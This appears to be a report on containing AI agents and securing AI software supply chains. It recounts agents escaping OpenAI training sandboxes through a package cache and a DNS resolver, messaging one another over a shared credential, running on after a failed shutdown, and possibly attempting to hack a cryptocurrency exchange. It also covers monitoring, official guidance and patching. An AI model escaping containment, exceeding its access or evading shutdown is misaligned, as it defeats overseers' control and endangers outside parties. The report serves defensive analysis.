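A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because software can retry many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.01% chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that finds a working flaw can reuse it and tell other agents. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", and warns that models may attack the controls themselves.

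### Shortening the delay

An inventory lists the software a company runs, including the components inside other products. Without one, a team may not know that it has to replace a malicious version of LiteLLM, which many users received as part of another tool.

Fast patching carries some risk because a new release can be malicious. The malicious LiteLLM releases stayed on PyPI for a few hours at most, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. But the first attack on Marimo came within hours of the disclosure of its vulnerability, so a day's wait would have been too long. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates, install urgent security fixes at once and disconnect exposed servers until they are patched.

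An alert shortens an attack only if somebody stops the run. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw agents moving through the network but let the test continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter rule the company has since adopted. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff will sometimes stop harmless work under this rule, because they have to act before they know what happened.

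### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test and began requiring a small virtual machine for every workload in its research container system. At first it denied these workloads all outbound network access. It also cut them off from the package cache, and later removed the cache from the system.

OpenAI then began isolating risky code from the network at two separate layers, the sandbox and the wider cluster. It also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Risky workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, but some tasks can use a service that supplies cached internet content. That service needs close scrutiny, because the package cache in July was also a limited, approved connection.

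When the technical report came out in August, the company was also developing agents that use its own models to test these barriers continuously. It argues that one test is not enough, because several changes that look harmless can together open a gap.

### The September escape

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls, another agent escaped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent was working on an information-search task without internet access. It could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and it used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. The July escape also went through a supporting service.

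Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months.

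In October OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and a large test in which its strongest models attacked the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. The test was meant to find such weaknesses, but finding several suggests that others may remain.

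Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly said the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxes and monitoring with alignment training and safeguards that block dangerous activity.

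### Official guidance

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats AI security as part of ordinary computer security, because AI systems run on the same kinds of software, machines and networks.

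Much of the advice is about limiting agents' access. Agents should have only the permissions a task needs, and their credentials should expire when it ends. Companies should check permissions at every request, because an intruder may have taken over a component since the agent started. They should also prevent agents from changing logs. Eleven days before OpenAI's agents began using a shared credential to exchange messages, the guidance warned against sharing fixed keys between agents.

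To reduce exposure and delay, the agencies recommend safe default settings, a register of approved outside components, and monitoring that can raise an alert or pause an agent. They also recommend a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. For AI development, they refer readers to other documents, including a 2025 guide from the US National Security Agency on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems.

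The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many developers already run coding agents with their own permissions, so following this advice would mean giving up a popular way of working. The guidance also lists more than 100 recommendations without ranking them or estimating their costs, which makes it hard for a small team to know where to start.

### Evidence that defences work

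Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In the March attack on LiteLLM, pinning component versions protected users of the official Docker image but not people who installed the newest release. The two groups are fairly comparable because they used the same product at the same time.

OpenAI's detection also seems to have improved. In July, agents reached the internet more than 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, compared with 15 minutes in September. But these are only two incidents, and the September agent may have been easier to notice.

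The number of reported escapes is harder to interpret. Kahn writes that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents after the Hugging Face attack, but none between July 20 and the September escape. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks during that period and many other workloads for longer, so its agents had fewer chances to escape. The record may also be incomplete. Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

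According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), replacing credentials in bulk and using immutable infrastructure (replacing machines instead of repairing them) helped the response to the break-in. These measures limit the damage from an intrusion but do little to prevent one.

### Slower research

Isolation slows research. In July, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". By August, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. A lab that monitored everything with a fixed supply of computing power would have to cut the monitored work by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2).

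Defences can also delay safety research, because it needs the same models and machines. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced the delay but did not remove it.

A lab can limit the cost by reserving the strictest controls for its riskiest work. OpenAI applies them to its Astra models and to all work related to hacking. A lab can also build isolation in from the start, which makes an emergency pause less likely. After the July attack, OpenAI had to halt running workloads and check each one before restarting it. Even with early isolation, a lab still has to pay for monitoring and prepare software packages in advance.

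### Patches and reproducible experiments

Researchers repeating an experiment may need the exact software versions they used before. An update can change the results or stop an old checkpoint from loading, as PyTorch's stricter default did.

Research teams can often keep old software if they isolate it. For example, if an experiment depends on PyTorch 2.5.1, in which a malicious checkpoint can run code even when loading is restricted, the team can save that version in an image and run it in a virtual machine with no network connection and no keys. The team can also compare each checkpoint's digest with the one recorded during the original experiment. An attacker would then need a file that was already malicious when its digest was recorded, and would have little to steal.

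Isolation does not help when the flaw affects the result. If a grader marked correct answers as wrong, an exact rerun would repeat the mistake, so the researchers should publish the corrected score beside the old one.

### Volunteer maintainers and automated reports

Volunteers maintain much of the software that AI companies use, and automated vulnerability reports can take up time they need to fix bugs. Most of the AI-generated reports that curl's maintainer examined described minor flaws or no vulnerability.

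The companies that send these reports can do more of the work by confirming each flaw, supplying a tested fix and sending reports only as fast as the maintainers can handle them. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the Artifactory flaws and check the patches, but JFrog has paid staff, and a volunteer would need more help. Someone also has to review fixes written by AI, since many of those tested by Ma and colleagues failed.

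Maintainers can save effort by retiring old or risky features, as vLLM's developers did with their old engine, instead of repairing each one. This does little for users who still depend on those features. Companies that rely on a project can also pay for its maintenance.

Operators can usually make a patch less urgent, without waiting for the maintainers, by blocking outside access to the server and keeping valuable keys off it. But many people install these tools with the default settings and never set up a firewall or a separate credential, so they depend on maintainers to make the defaults safe.
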